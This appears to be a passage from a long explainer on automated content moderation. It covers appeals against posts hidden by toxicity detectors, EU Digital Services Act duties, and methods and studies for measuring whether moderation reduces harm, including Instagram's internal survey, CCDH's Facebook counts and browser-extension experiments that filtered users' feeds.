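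The notice identifies the post and the rule, states that software made the decision, and gives the author a simple way to object. It should go out as soon as the tool hides a post, not only after a moderator removes it. Like the forum's prompts to authors, the notice can leave out the exact word that triggered the flag.

A moderator who wasn't involved in the original decision should handle the appeal. They should read the whole thread and decide before they look at the tool's score. This needn't take much time. With the high threshold, moderators would remove about 54 harmful comments and five harmless ones a day. If members appealed a tenth of the harmful removals and a fifth of the harmless ones, the forum would get about six appeals a day.

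Large platforms are less clear about who hears an appeal. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) promises that people will make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, but makes no such promise for individual posts. In June, the Oversight Board said one account ban raised "serious questions" about due process, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026).

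If the appeal succeeds, the forum should restore the post, move it back to the top, remove any warning from the author's record and apologise. A question restored after two days would otherwise be far down the page, where few people will see it. The forum should also check other posts that the tool removed for the same reason, since most authors never appeal. After the word filter on Reddit caught "entrenched", for example, the sensible next step would have been to search for every other comment with that word.

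That silence also makes successful appeals a poor measure of accuracy. Suppose a forum removes 1,000 comments and 100 of those removals are wrong. If only 20 of the 100 authors appeal and moderators restore 16 comments, the forum will record an error rate of 1.6% when the true rate is 10%. The forum should therefore also review a random sample of removals that nobody appealed.

The forum should use both kinds of correction to improve the tool. Moderators can record whether the detector misclassified the comment, the rule was unclear or a colleague made a mistake, because each needs a different fix. They can add a misclassified comment to the written rule as an example or correct its label in the training data. If the forum used only successful appeals, the corrections would come mostly from confident, persistent members and underrepresent newcomers who gave up.

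### What EU law requires

The Digital Services Act makes parts of this procedure compulsory for many services with users in the EU. Companies that host people's posts must give the author a clear and specific explanation when they remove, hide or demote a post because it is illegal or breaks their terms. The explanation must include the facts behind the decision, the law or rule the post broke, whether software was used to detect the post or make the decision, and how to challenge it. Exceptions include deceptive commercial spam sent in bulk. Silently hiding an ordinary member's comment, as the Nextdoor filter did, would generally conflict with this duty.

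Online platforms must also accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Someone who reported a post, such as the target of an attack, can also complain if the platform left it up. A person whose complaint fails can go to a certified independent body, although its decision doesn't bind the platform. Companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets are generally exempt from the rules on complaints, but they must still explain their decisions.

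The Act doesn't allow platforms to decide complaints by automated means alone, and it requires qualified staff to supervise the process. It doesn't specify how long a person must spend on each complaint, so a reviewer who approves the software's answer after a few seconds could repeat the software's mistake.

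## Measuring whether members experience less harm

Appeals show a forum which removals were wrong, but not whether members are harmed less often. To measure that, a forum could count the rule-breaking content people still see, the complaints they send or the abuse that outside researchers find, or it could ask its members about the harm they experience. These measures can move in different directions, and a forum could improve any of them without helping anyone.

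| Measure | What it counts | What it misses | How it could improve without helping anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of views that fall on content judged to break the rules | Hurtful content that the rules allow, and how badly each view hurt | The platform loosens its rules |
| Member reports | Complaints | Everyone who is hurt and stays silent | People decide that reporting is pointless |
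| Outside counts | Public posts that researchers judge abusive | Private messages, and usually how many people saw each post | The platform cleans up only the pages that researchers watch |
| Surveys | People who say something hurt them | People who have left or don't answer | The people who were hurt leave |

### Prevalence

Meta has long preferred the first measure, prevalence, which Facebook (2021) called its most important metric in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*. Of the hate speech the company was removing by then, its software found over 97% before anyone reported it, but that percentage excludes hate speech that went undetected.

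To measure prevalence, staff take a random sample of views and count how many were of content that breaks the rules. A post with a million views is a million times more likely to be sampled than a post with one. *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (Facebook, 2019) explains that the sample can include violations that people saw before the software detected them, that were waiting for review, that a reviewer wrongly cleared, or that nobody noticed. The company compared this to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air.

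Prevalence is an average, so it doesn't show whether some members see far more harmful posts than others, just as a city's average air quality doesn't show that people beside a motorway breathe worse air. If members all view about the same number of posts, a prevalence of 0.1% could mean that everyone sees one harmful post in every 1,000, or that one member in 100 sees one in every ten while the rest see none.

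Prevalence can be low even when many members accurately report bad experiences in a survey. If each member sees 1,000 posts a week, and one view in 1,000 is of a post that breaks a rule, about 63% of members will see at least one violation in a given week, assuming violations are spread randomly.

Prevalence also depends on the rules and on the people who apply them. Meta rewrote its hate speech policy in January 2025. According to *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneide, 2025), the new policy significantly broadened what Meta allows. A post that became acceptable that month stopped counting towards prevalence, even if the same people saw it and felt the same about it.

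Changes in how reviewers label content can also affect measured prevalence. When Meta reported in late 2025 that bullying and harassment had become more prevalent on Facebook, it said this was largely because it had changed how it trained reviewers. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) gave a similar reason for a rise in violent content. If changes in training can raise measured prevalence when members' experience hasn't changed, they can also lower it.

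A forum can check whether a change in its rules or labellers has altered measured prevalence by keeping a few hundred old sampled views and having people relabel them after each change. If the share of the old sample labelled harmful falls from 2% to 1.5% under a new rule, a similar fall in new samples isn't evidence of improvement.

Pinterest uses AI to help label its samples, so it can estimate prevalence every day. A forum that copies this shouldn't label its samples with the same model that flags its comments, because the model would miss the same kinds of harm both times.

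### Two removals for every 10,000 people

Member reports are cheap to count, but they are a very poor guide to how many people are hurt. In an email to Meta's leaders in 2021, Bejar wrote that 51% of Instagram users had a negative experience in any given week. Only 1% of those people reported the content, and only 2% of those who reported it got it taken down. For every 10,000 people who had a bad experience, that makes 100 reports and two removals:

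10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2

Instagram did not necessarily fail the other 9,998. Some of the content may have come down without a report from them, and Bejar's earlier work had shown that much of what upsets people breaks no rule. The 51% also includes many experiences that no moderator could remove.

A change in the number of reports is also hard to interpret. Reports fall if there is less abuse, but also if people give up on reporting. In a UK survey from January 2023, only 18% of people who had reported content were always satisfied with the outcome, compared with more than 60% of those who had blocked or unfollowed someone. A forum that starts responding to reports properly may well receive more reports.

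### Instagram's survey of bad experiences

The 51% matches a survey that Instagram ran in the summer of 2021, called the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF). Internal slides by Instagram (2024), which became public in a lawsuit, describe the method. Researchers wrote questions on 22 issues and asked each person in a random sample of users about five of them, chosen at random. A typical question was "Have you ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram?", with the possible answers "Yes, during the last 7 days," "Yes, but more than 7 days ago" and "No."

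People who reported at least one experience got follow-up questions about a single experience, including where on Instagram it happened, how often, what they felt and for how long, and whether it had discouraged them from posting.

51.6% of respondents had experienced at least one of the five issues they were asked about in the past week. This total overstates harm on Instagram because the full list of 22 issues included annoyances such as seeing too many ads, having too small an audience and the app crashing. It also understates how many people had experienced any of the 22 issues, because nobody was asked about more than five. The results for single issues are therefore much more useful.

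Among 13- to 15-year-olds, 27.4% of girls and 14.6% of boys had felt worse about themselves in the past week because of other people's posts. Boys were more likely than girls to have been bullied (14.4% compared with 8.6%). Unwanted sexual advances came through private messages 68.6% of the time. A prevalence measure would include the posts that made teenagers feel worse about themselves only if those posts also broke a rule.

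BEEF also had a comparison group, which most surveys of online harm lack. Instagram had kept some users on a version of the app without the changes its well-being team made in the first half of 2021, and it surveyed them alongside everyone else. Users with the changes were less likely to say they had encountered disturbing images or trouble posting, and more likely to worry about how Instagram used their data. The other issues Instagram compared showed no significant difference, although the researchers had planned a sample large enough to detect a gap of one percentage point.

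That result should worry anyone who judges a safety team by the features it launches. But it covers only six months of work, and some of the changes may have needed longer to have an effect.

### Why one figure fell from 24.4% to 13%

Bejar first told Meta's leaders that 24.4% of 13- to 15-year-olds had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week. The research team later revised this figure to 13%. In his testimony, Bejar gives no reason for the change.

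The other early figures also shrank. Bejar's figures were 21.8% for being the target of bullying and 39.4% for feeling worse about oneself, and the results for girls and boys in the later slides suggest that both fell by roughly half. The wording of the question about sexual advances may have affected its own figure, because a 13-year-old has to decide what counts as one, but it wouldn't explain these other drops. A change in how the team cleaned or weighted the answers could, and so could mistakenly counting people who had answered "more than 7 days ago", but neither explanation has been confirmed.

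The revision shows that a headline figure can halve without any change in what happened to teenagers, but it can't show how much wording matters. A forum should decide on its questions and method of calculation before the first survey, keep both the same afterwards, and save the raw answers in case it has to recalculate.

Meta's leaders have dismissed this kind of evidence. Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026) quotes Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, saying in a deposition that self-reported surveys are "notoriously problematic." A Meta spokesperson pointed out that the survey dated from 2021. Bejar has an interest too, since he testified for four US states in their case against Meta in August. *Former Meta engineer says Instagram took a 'don't ask, don't tell' approach* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company rejects the states'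 claims.

Mosseri has a point, because people misremember dates, interpret questions differently and sometimes don't finish. Only 67.5% of BEEF's respondents reached the last question. But there is no way to measure experienced harm without asking people. Most of these problems would affect a comparison group about equally, so the difference between the two groups is more trustworthy than either group's percentage.

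### Trends in the US and the UK

Outside researchers can run surveys without a platform's help. In the Neely Social Media Index, a panel of US adults report, for each platform they use, whether they personally witnessed or experienced something there in the past 28 days that affected them negatively. Those who say yes then choose a topic, such as politics or crime, and say how it affected them, for example by making them angry or less trusting of others. Researchers have since used the index's questions in an experiment on how platforms rank posts.

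*How negative experiences on social media changed in the last 12 months*, from the newsletter psychoftech, reported that a third of US adults had a negative experience on at least one platform in early 2023, compared with 26.75% a year later. Almost all of the fall came in autumn 2023. The share of users with a negative experience fell by 37% on Nextdoor, 36% on Reddit, 34% on TikTok and 21% on Facebook. Slight rises on Instagram and Discord were not statistically significant.

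Repeat participants may have learned that a "yes" brings more questions and started saying "no" to save time. The newsletter describes this as very unlikely, mainly because the fall was concentrated on a few platforms, including some that had changed how they handled moderation or political content. That's a good argument that saving time doesn't explain the whole fall, but it doesn't show that moderation caused it, since there was no comparison group and the news had also changed. People in the first wave, for example, had often mentioned a school shooting in Nashville.

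The index also counts some experiences that a forum wouldn't want to prevent. On Nextdoor, many people were upset to learn about a crime near their home, but a follow-up study found that they still valued those conversations about crime. A survey therefore has to ask members what happened, as well as whether they had an upsetting experience.

Bright, Enock and colleagues (2024) also asked about harm from moderation in their UK survey of 1,067 adults, *Understanding engagement with platform safety technology for reducing exposure to online harms*. Of the respondents, 67% had seen content online that they considered harmful, 31% had received some directly, and 26% had had a platform remove something they posted. About half of the people whose content was removed had appealed, and 30% of those who appealed, only about 40 people, were satisfied with the response.

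The 26% doesn't measure wrongful removals, because the researchers didn't ask whether the content had broken a rule. Still, a forum should ask about both abuse and removals, as the researchers did. If it asks only about abuse, a tool that hides half of all comments could look like a success.

The survey is less useful as a model for tracking change because its questions weren't limited to a set period. Someone who saw one harmful post in 2015 would still count in 2023, so the 67% figure could hardly fall even if every platform suddenly became safe.

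### Did hateful comments on Facebook quadruple?

When Meta loosened its rules in January 2025, it also stopped using software to look for many kinds of violation. In June 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published a report on the consequences. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, introduced the report by stating that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled.

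According to *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed*, CCDH examined only comments on Facebook posts by the 50 Republicans and 50 Democrats in the House of Representatives with the most followers on the platform. It collected nearly 8 million comments from the six months before and after Meta changed its speech rules, and used AI to find those that broke Meta's current rules. Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026) adds that the models were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.1, and that they were about 79% accurate in a manual check.

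The total number of comments in the sample also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million. Dividing by those totals gives a different picture.

| Type of comment | Six months before | Six months after | Change in number | Per 10,000 comments, before | Per 10,000 comments, after | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 4.2 times | 8 | 14 | 1.7 times |
| Hate | 6,900 | 30,000 | 4.3 times | 31 | 54 | 1.7 times |
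| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 2.5 times | 71 | 71 | None |

The number of threats matters more to the politicians, who faced four times as many, while the rate of threats among comments is closer to what someone scrolling through would notice. The increase in comments is also partly connected to Meta's decisions, because the company had also started recommending more political content.

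The AI's mistakes probably don't explain the increase. If it wrongly labelled the same small share of harmless comments as hateful in both periods, those errors would have grown only 2.5-fold, in line with the total number of comments, and would have made the rise in real hate look smaller than it was. CCDH also applied the same rules to both periods, which makes its count more consistent than a prevalence figure based on the rules in force at the time.

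The cause is much less certain. The months before the change included a presidential election, and the months after it were the first of a new administration. CCDH would have a stronger case if it had tracked replies to the same politicians on a platform that hadn't changed its rules. When CCDH collected the comments also matters, because if it collected them all at the end, Meta, the politicians' staff and the commenters had more time to delete the older ones.

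Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025. Both sides could be right, because comments on 100 politicians' posts are a tiny share of what people see on Facebook, and the looser rules were already in force for nearly all of 2025.

Removal counts also can't show whether members experience less harm. Meta removed 5.8 million pieces of hateful content from Facebook in the last quarter of 2024 and 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025, a fall of 79%. The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content* reports that Benjamin Good, a policy director at Meta, told a royal commission he didn't know why. Good agreed that some content might stay up because nobody reported it, but said the new approach was less prone to wrongful removals. The fall could reflect unreported content staying up, fewer wrongful removals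 and the looser rules.

Researchers at the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, ran their own classifier on 337,763 comments on the Facebook pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress. According to JNS, Meta responded that all but one of the examples in the ADL's report would also have been allowed before January 2025. If so, the new rules weren't the reason those comments were allowed, but people may have found them just as hurtful.

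Outside counts are valuable because a platform doesn't control them. The platform can still respond to them selectively, and many of the comments CCDH cited disappeared from Facebook hours before the report came out. CCDH's figures are good evidence that prominent politicians faced more abuse, but they show very little about members of an ordinary Facebook group.

### A survey that a forum could run

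Suppose the parenting forum wants to know whether hiding flagged comments reduces hurt. It could ask members:

1. "In the last 7 days, did anything you saw or received on this forum hurt or upset you?"
2. "What happened?" The options could be an attack on the member, an attack on somebody else, a painful subject, and something else, with a box for details.
3. "How much did it affect you, from 0 to 10, and for how long?"
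4. "In the last 7 days, did you decide not to post something because you were afraid of the replies?"
5. "In the last 7 days, did we hide or remove anything of yours that should have stayed up?"

The first question doesn't mention rules or toxicity, so members apply their own definition of harm. The fifth asks about flags that members consider wrongful. People who answer "no" to the first question should get about as many other questions as those who answer "yes", so that nobody learns to say "no" to finish sooner. Instagram did something like this with its BEEF survey.

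Members can remember a week fairly well. A 28-day window, like the Neely index's, would catch more incidents, including rarer ones, but members would forget or misdate more of them. Either window will do if the forum uses the same one in every survey.

The forum should run the survey once before it turns the tool on and again about three months later, avoiding holidays and weeks with a big argument. A before-and-after comparison is still weak evidence by itself, as the dispute about Facebook shows.

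A better design hides flagged comments from a randomly chosen half of the members, as Nextdoor did in its trials. Threats should be hidden from everyone. The two groups will still affect each other, because members who can see an insult may reply to it angrily, and everyone can read the reply. This makes the tool look less effective than it is, unless the software hides those replies too.

Some actions, such as removing a comment, affect every member and can't be limited to half of them. In that case, the parenting forum could compare itself with a similar forum that isn't changing anything. If the share of members hurt falls from 26% to 22% on the parenting forum and from 26% to 24% on the other, the tool may account for two of the four percentage points.

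People who have left are the easiest to overlook. Suppose 260 of 1,000 members (26%) are hurt in a typical week, and 60 of them leave for good. If nothing else changes, 200 of the remaining 940 members, or 21%, will report being hurt in the next survey. The rate will have fallen by almost five points because members who were hurt left the forum.

To avoid this, the forum should draw up its list of people before the trial begins and email everyone on it at the end, including those who no longer visit. It should ask former members when and why they left, and compare how many people in each group left the forum. Many won't answer, so it should also check whether similar shares of each group replied.

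### How many people it takes

Small changes take surprisingly large surveys to detect. Suppose 26% of members have a bad experience without the tool, close to the Neely figure, and 23% do with it. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.26 and p₂ is 0.23, which gives:

n = 7.84 × (0.1924 + 0.1771) ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 3,200

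The 7.84 comes from two conventional choices, 5% significance and 80% power. With these, a forum would wrongly find a difference one time in 20 if its tool did nothing, and would detect the fall four times in five if the tool achieved it.

The forum needs 3,200 completed surveys in each group, so it has to invite about 19,200 members in total if a third of them reply. Detecting a one-point change, as Instagram planned to do, requires a much larger sample. For a fall from 13% to 12%, the same formula gives about 17,000 completed surveys per group.

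A survey with 200 people in each group would reliably detect only a fall from 26% to about 15% or lower, which few tools are likely to achieve. The tool in the first section's example cut views of hurtful comments by 21%. That would lower the share of members hurt to about 20.5% at best, and detecting the change would take roughly 900 people per group. The share would fall less if the same members usually see several hurtful comments a week, because someone who sees three instead of four still answers "yes."

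A small survey that finds no clear difference is not evidence that the tool has failed. If 26% of 200 members without the tool and 23% of 200 members with it had a bad experience, the true effect could plausibly be anything from an 11-point improvement to a 5-point worsening.

### What a small community can do instead

A forum with 400 willing members can learn more by surveying them several times. In the Neely panel, the correlation between people's answers in different waves was about 0.35, so each new answer adds a good deal of information. If the parenting forum's members are similar, averaging four monthly surveys of 200 people per group is about as informative as surveying 390 per group once. The forum could then detect a fall from 26% to about 18%. It could still miss smaller falls, and some members will tire of answering four surveys.

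A forum could also run the study jointly with other forums. Sixteen forums with 200 people in each group would have 3,200 per group in total. They would need to use the same questions and similar tools, and each would have to assign its own members at random.

Most small communities would do better to measure exposure precisely and learn about hurt by talking with members. They can reuse the view counts and monthly checks from testing the detector. If views of harmful content fall by half, that is at least a good reason to expect less hurt.

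The forum could then interview 10 or 15 people, including some whom other members have attacked, some whose posts the tool has wrongly hidden, and a few who have left. That is too few people to estimate percentages, but enough to discover kinds of harm that the tool misses.

A forum can send one question to everyone who reports a comment. Bejar's team at Facebook concluded that the best way to measure whether its support tools worked was to ask, "Did you get help with what you needed?" If the forum gets 20 reports a month, a moderator can read every answer and write back to the people who said no.

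## What happened to people when toxic content was hidden from them

Nextdoor's second trial cut views of offensive comments by 70%, but Nextdoor didn't ask members whether they felt any better. Outside researchers can study this question without a platform's help. They pay volunteers to install a browser extension, a small program that can hide parts of web pages on the volunteer's own computer, and survey them before and after.

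### Changing a feed inside the browser

A typical experiment goes like this:

1. The volunteer installs the extension and fills in a survey, and the software assigns them at random to a group.
2. When they open Facebook, the extension reads the text of each post as the page loads and gets a toxicity score for it.
3. If the score is above a threshold, the extension hides the post, and the posts below move up to fill the gap.
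4. The extension records what the platform sent and what the volunteer saw, so researchers can check how much toxic content the filter removed.

In one such experiment, hiding a post took about 0.4 seconds. Platforms load most posts before the user scrolls to them, so volunteers rarely see one disappear.

The method is limited to desktop browsers, so the same person still sees an unfiltered feed on their phone. Like a personal filter, it also changes only what that person sees.

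### Symptoms got worse

In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) used this method on Facebook, X and Reddit. They used social media ads and a panel of paid survey takers to recruit Americans who used these sites on a desktop computer. The recruitment materials promised people a paid chance to improve their social media experience and didn't mention hiding content. The study ran in two waves, one during the 2024 US election campaign and the other from May to September 2025.

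The software assigned people to one of four groups:

- For about 30%, it hid posts and comments with a Perspective score above 0.33.
- For another 30%, it also hid content that scored high for "alienation", meaning language that treats opponents as inferior or as not belonging. This added only 1.5 percentage points to the share of the feed hidden.
- For 20%, it hid content at random, in roughly similar amounts.
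- For 20%, it hid nothing.

The main analysis compares the first two groups with the last two, using the 664 people who completed the six-week survey and used the extension at least once. The filter hid almost all toxic content, which by the study's threshold made up 7.75% of what the comparison groups saw and 0.05% of what the filtered groups saw.

Participants answered two standard questionnaires, the GAD-7 for anxiety and the PHQ-8 for depression, about the previous two weeks. The results below compare how each group changed after the experiment began.

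| Measure | Effect of hiding toxic content |
|---|---|
| Anxiety and depression symptoms combined | 0.15 SD worse |
| Anxiety, from 0 to 21 | 0.7 points higher |
| Depression, from 0 to 24 | 0.9 points higher |
| Share of people with at least moderate symptoms of either | 12.1 percentage points higher |
| Loneliness | 0.34 SD higher |
| Belief that one has more good qualities than other people | 0.19 SD lower |
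| Anger, fear of missing out, perceived discrimination | No clear change |

Hiding toxic content plausibly worsened symptoms by 0.05 to 0.25 SD in the combined results. The effect was about a third the size of the improvement in a trial cited by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, in which access to the meditation app Headspace improved a similar measure by 0.46 SD after four weeks. Symptoms were still 0.13 SD worse at a twelve-week follow-up, though fewer people responded to it.

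Scores rose by less than one point on each scale, but the share of people at or above the cutoff for moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Both figures describe the same shift, because many people start just below the cutoff and can cross it by moving from 9 to 10. The researchers also rescaled the eight-question depression score to match a nine-question version, which in effect lowered the cutoff by a point. Without rescaling, the rise is 9.3 percentage points. A score at or above the cutoff is a reason for a proper assessment, not a diagnosis.

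The finding is compatible with earlier experiments in which people felt slightly better after they stopped using Facebook. People who leave Facebook escape its holiday photos and endless scrolling as well as its insults, so something other than the insults could have been making them feel worse.

### Why people might miss hostile posts

The researchers' main explanation is that toxic posts carry social information. If someone writes a furious, swearing post about being fired, a filter that hides it spares their friends the swearing, but those friends also don't find out about the lost job.

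Several results fit this explanation. Loneliness rose more than any other outcome. The estimated effect on symptoms was 0.17 SD for people who mainly used Facebook and 0.21 SD for those who mainly used X, but only 0.01 SD for those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics and often don't know each other. Among people who used the same mix of platforms, the effect was larger for those whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary accounts rather than celebrities and organisations.

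The effect also seemed to depend on people's politics. Symptoms worsened by 0.19 SD among Democrats and 0.16 SD among Republicans, but only 0.03 SD among independents. The effect was also larger for people who saw the other party as threatening, evil or less than human. Most of the toxic political posts with a clear leaning favoured the reader's own side, so the filter often hid attacks on the other side from people on the reader's own.

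A second explanation is that seeing other people behave badly makes readers feel good about their own behaviour. People thought less of themselves relative to others when toxic content was hidden, which fits this idea, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested.

The evidence for these explanations is much weaker than the evidence that symptoms rose. The loneliness figure comes from only 171 people. The researchers added the loneliness questions after the first wave's results surprised them, and a programming error dropped the question about feeling isolated. First-wave participants answered the loneliness questions only at twelve weeks, when the difference was 0.07 SD and could easily have been due to chance. Combining both waves gives a difference of 0.21 SD.

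Losing political allies also can't explain much of what happened on Facebook, where only about 9% of toxic posts were political. People whose feeds contained more toxic posts had more of them hidden, but weren't affected more than others. That is hard to reconcile with any theory in which losing posts caused the harm, unless a few posts from particular people mattered far more than the rest.

The differences between platforms are also only suggestive, because the study did not randomly assign participants to Reddit or Facebook. Reddit accounted for only about a quarter of participants' time on the three platforms, so the estimate for people who mainly used it is rough.

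### Objections that the checks answer

Hiding toxic content worsened symptoms by 0.20 SD compared with hiding content at random. Disruption to people's feeds probably doesn't explain much of this, because people who had random content hidden had slightly fewer symptoms than people whose feeds the extension left alone, although that difference of 0.08 SD could be chance.

Those two figures imply that symptoms were only about 0.12 SD (0.20 − 0.08) worse than with an untouched feed. This comparison matters most to a forum deciding whether to turn on a filter. If the 0.12 SD difference was estimated about as precisely as the comparison with random hiding, it is borderline statistically significant.

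Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also checked several other possibilities:

- **The election.** The effect was similar in both waves, so the campaign didn't cause it.
- **Guessing the purpose.** People in the filtered groups were no more likely to say that their social media experience had changed.
- **Dropping out.** Fewer than half of the 1,394 people who enrolled are in the main analysis, but the proportion was about the same with and without the filter.
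- **Switching to phones.** People with the filter didn't report moving their use to mobile apps.
- **Choices made during the analysis.** The analysis that the researchers had registered in advance gives an effect of 0.14 SD, which is almost the same.

Perspective's maker, Jigsaw, helped to fund the study. It had no obvious reason to want this result.

### Objections that remain

The sample was small for such a surprising claim. The researchers had planned to enrol about 2,578 people but got just over half of that because advertising cost more than they expected. In a study this size, an estimated effect has to be at least 0.10 SD to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, the study would usually have found no significant effect, and any significant result in that direction would have been at least double the true effect. Another team should repeat the experiment before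 anyone treats 0.15 SD as reliable.

The threshold, a Perspective score of 0.33, was also very low. Nextdoor's second filter used 0.70. By the study's interpretation, a score of 0.33 means that about a third of raters would call the post toxic. On the scaling described in the section on detectors, that score would halve the odds that a post is toxic.

At that threshold, the extension hid about one item in 12, whereas fewer than 1% of the random tweets in Tonneau and colleagues' study were hateful. This loose comparison suggests that much of what the extension hid was swearing, complaining and ordinary argument. The random-hiding group can't show whether losing such posts was the problem, because random hiding leaves most of them in place.

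*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey experiment with 4,120 people. Some saw a hateful post without swearing, and others saw a swearing post without hate. Participants then said how much pay they would want to read similar posts in future. There were signs that they wanted more pay for posts like the hateful one than for similar neutral posts, but swearing made no difference. They also found the hateful post less entertaining than a harmless equivalent, and the swearing post more entertaining. A general toxicity filter hides both kinds, so it removes some posts people enjoy along with those they dislike.

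The mental health experiment therefore tested one company's broad idea of toxicity rather than any community's definition of harm. A fairer test of moderation would compare thresholds of 0.33 and 0.8, or compare a general score with a rule that members had written.

Participants also couldn't choose what was hidden. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest covering toxic posts with a warning that readers can click through, or letting people set their own thresholds. Either would let a reader open a friend's angry post, but the experiment tested neither. Some of the hiding was visible, since hidden Facebook comments left the words "Deleted comment" behind.

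Filtering content only on computers probably made the effect look smaller. Participants said that about 60% of their Facebook use was on a computer, so they still saw plenty of unfiltered content on their phones. But people who browse mostly on a computer may differ from those who don't, and people willing to install unfamiliar software for money may differ from those who aren't. In addition, 31% of participants already had at least moderate symptoms at the start. These differences don't make the comparison between groups unfair, but the result may not apply to other people, such as teenagers on Instagram.

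### Too few targets to show a benefit

Most people who see an insult online aren't its target, so a study of average users could miss a large benefit to the few who are targets.

Suppose 5% of the 664 participants, or about 33 people, were regular targets of abuse, and the filter improved their symptoms by 0.5 SD. That would be a bigger benefit than Headspace provided, but it would improve the overall average by only 0.025 SD (0.05 × 0.5), far too little to notice. The other 95% would need to get worse by about 0.18 SD to produce the reported average worsening of 0.15 SD.

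Analysing the 33 targets separately wouldn't help much, because with so few people the study could reliably detect only an improvement of roughly 0.6 standard deviations or more.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues acknowledge that they measured effects on people who see toxic content, not on its targets. They compared women and non-White participants with White men and found no clear difference in symptoms. Loneliness rose more among women and non-White participants, but that difference could be due to chance. Belonging to one of these groups is also a poor indicator of who had received abuse.

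The extension protected targets poorly. It didn't filter private messages, where most of the unwanted sexual advances in Instagram's survey occurred, and it couldn't stop other people from reading and repeating a public attack. A forum does more for the target of an attack by removing it for everyone, so the study can't show how much that removal helps.

The researchers cite evidence that reducing hateful content online can reduce hate crimes offline, a benefit that surveys of readers' moods wouldn't measure. They don't conclude that platforms should stop moderating.

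### Five other feeds, tested for six months

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment that changed people's feeds less drastically. They tested five ways of choosing and ordering posts on Facebook, X and Reddit, mainly to reduce hostility between Democrats and Republicans, but they also asked about well-being and experiences online. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025 and included 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week.

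This extension intercepted the first few dozen posts that a platform sent and passed them to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the page displayed them. The comparison group's posts also went through the server but came back unchanged, so everyone had a similar delay.

The researchers measured experiences with questions from the Neely index, combining good experiences, such as meaningful connections, with bad ones. In the table, a negative number means experiences or well-being got worse, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

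| Version of the feed | What it did | Experiences (SD) | Well-being (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity | −0.025 | −0.006 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats and outrage | −0.016 | 0.003 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.064* | 0.013 |
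| Add News | Added posts from reliable news outlets | −0.068* | −0.016 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones likely to interest both parties | −0.010 | −0.013 |
| All five combined | | −0.038* | −0.003 |

Overall, experiences got slightly worse, mostly because of two versions that put unfamiliar posts into people's feeds. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that bad news and challenging opinions can be unpleasant, or that people missed the posts they lost. The second explanation can't apply to Add News, which didn't remove any posts. Diverse Approval also replaced posts, but didn't cause a clear decline. The content of the new posts may matter more than whether they replaced others.

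For a community considering a flagging tool, the most relevant version is the one that moved toxic posts down. It caused no significant decline in experiences, but its effect could plausibly range from a decline of 0.05 SD to an improvement of 0.02 SD. It could therefore have been as bad as the average of the five versions, and it almost certainly didn't make experiences much better.

That version's result for well-being is harder to reconcile with the mental health experiment. The plausible range is about 0.05 SD in either direction, which excludes a decline of 0.15 SD. Both experiments used Perspective scores on the same three platforms, and some researchers worked on both.

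The two results don't directly contradict each other. Moving a post down leaves it available to anyone who keeps scrolling, and this version also moved kinder posts up. The well-being questions covered whether people felt cheerful, calm and rested, not symptoms of anxiety or depression. Still, if hiding toxic posts were generally bad for people, the larger experiment should probably have shown some sign of it. That it didn't is another reason to wait for a replication.

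Because the score combines good and bad experiences, a lower score could mean that people saw more upsetting posts, or that they learned less and made fewer meaningful connections. People also saw a weekly question in their feeds about whether reading the platform that day had made them angry, sad or disgusted. This more direct measure showed no significant effect, but few people answered the question.

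Only 3,739 people completed the final survey. A similar proportion of each group answered at least one later survey, so dropout is unlikely to explain the differences between the groups.

### People used the sites less

Two other experiments measured what people did after their feeds changed. In the field experiment that accompanied their 2025 survey, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter ads, and recorded their normal use for two weeks. For the next six weeks, the extension hid toxic text from some of them on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. It used the Detoxify classifier with a threshold of 0.3 and hid about 7% of posts, comments and replies.

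People with the filter spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook (a 9% drop) and saw 27% fewer ads there. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mostly other social media. Platforms that earn money from ads therefore have a reason to leave some toxic content up.

People who used the site less weren't necessarily worse off. Someone may hate a vicious argument and still be unable to resist opening the comments. In the survey experiment, people who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click through to the comments, even though they earned nothing extra for doing so. A forum that judges its tool by visits could mistake this curiosity for satisfaction.

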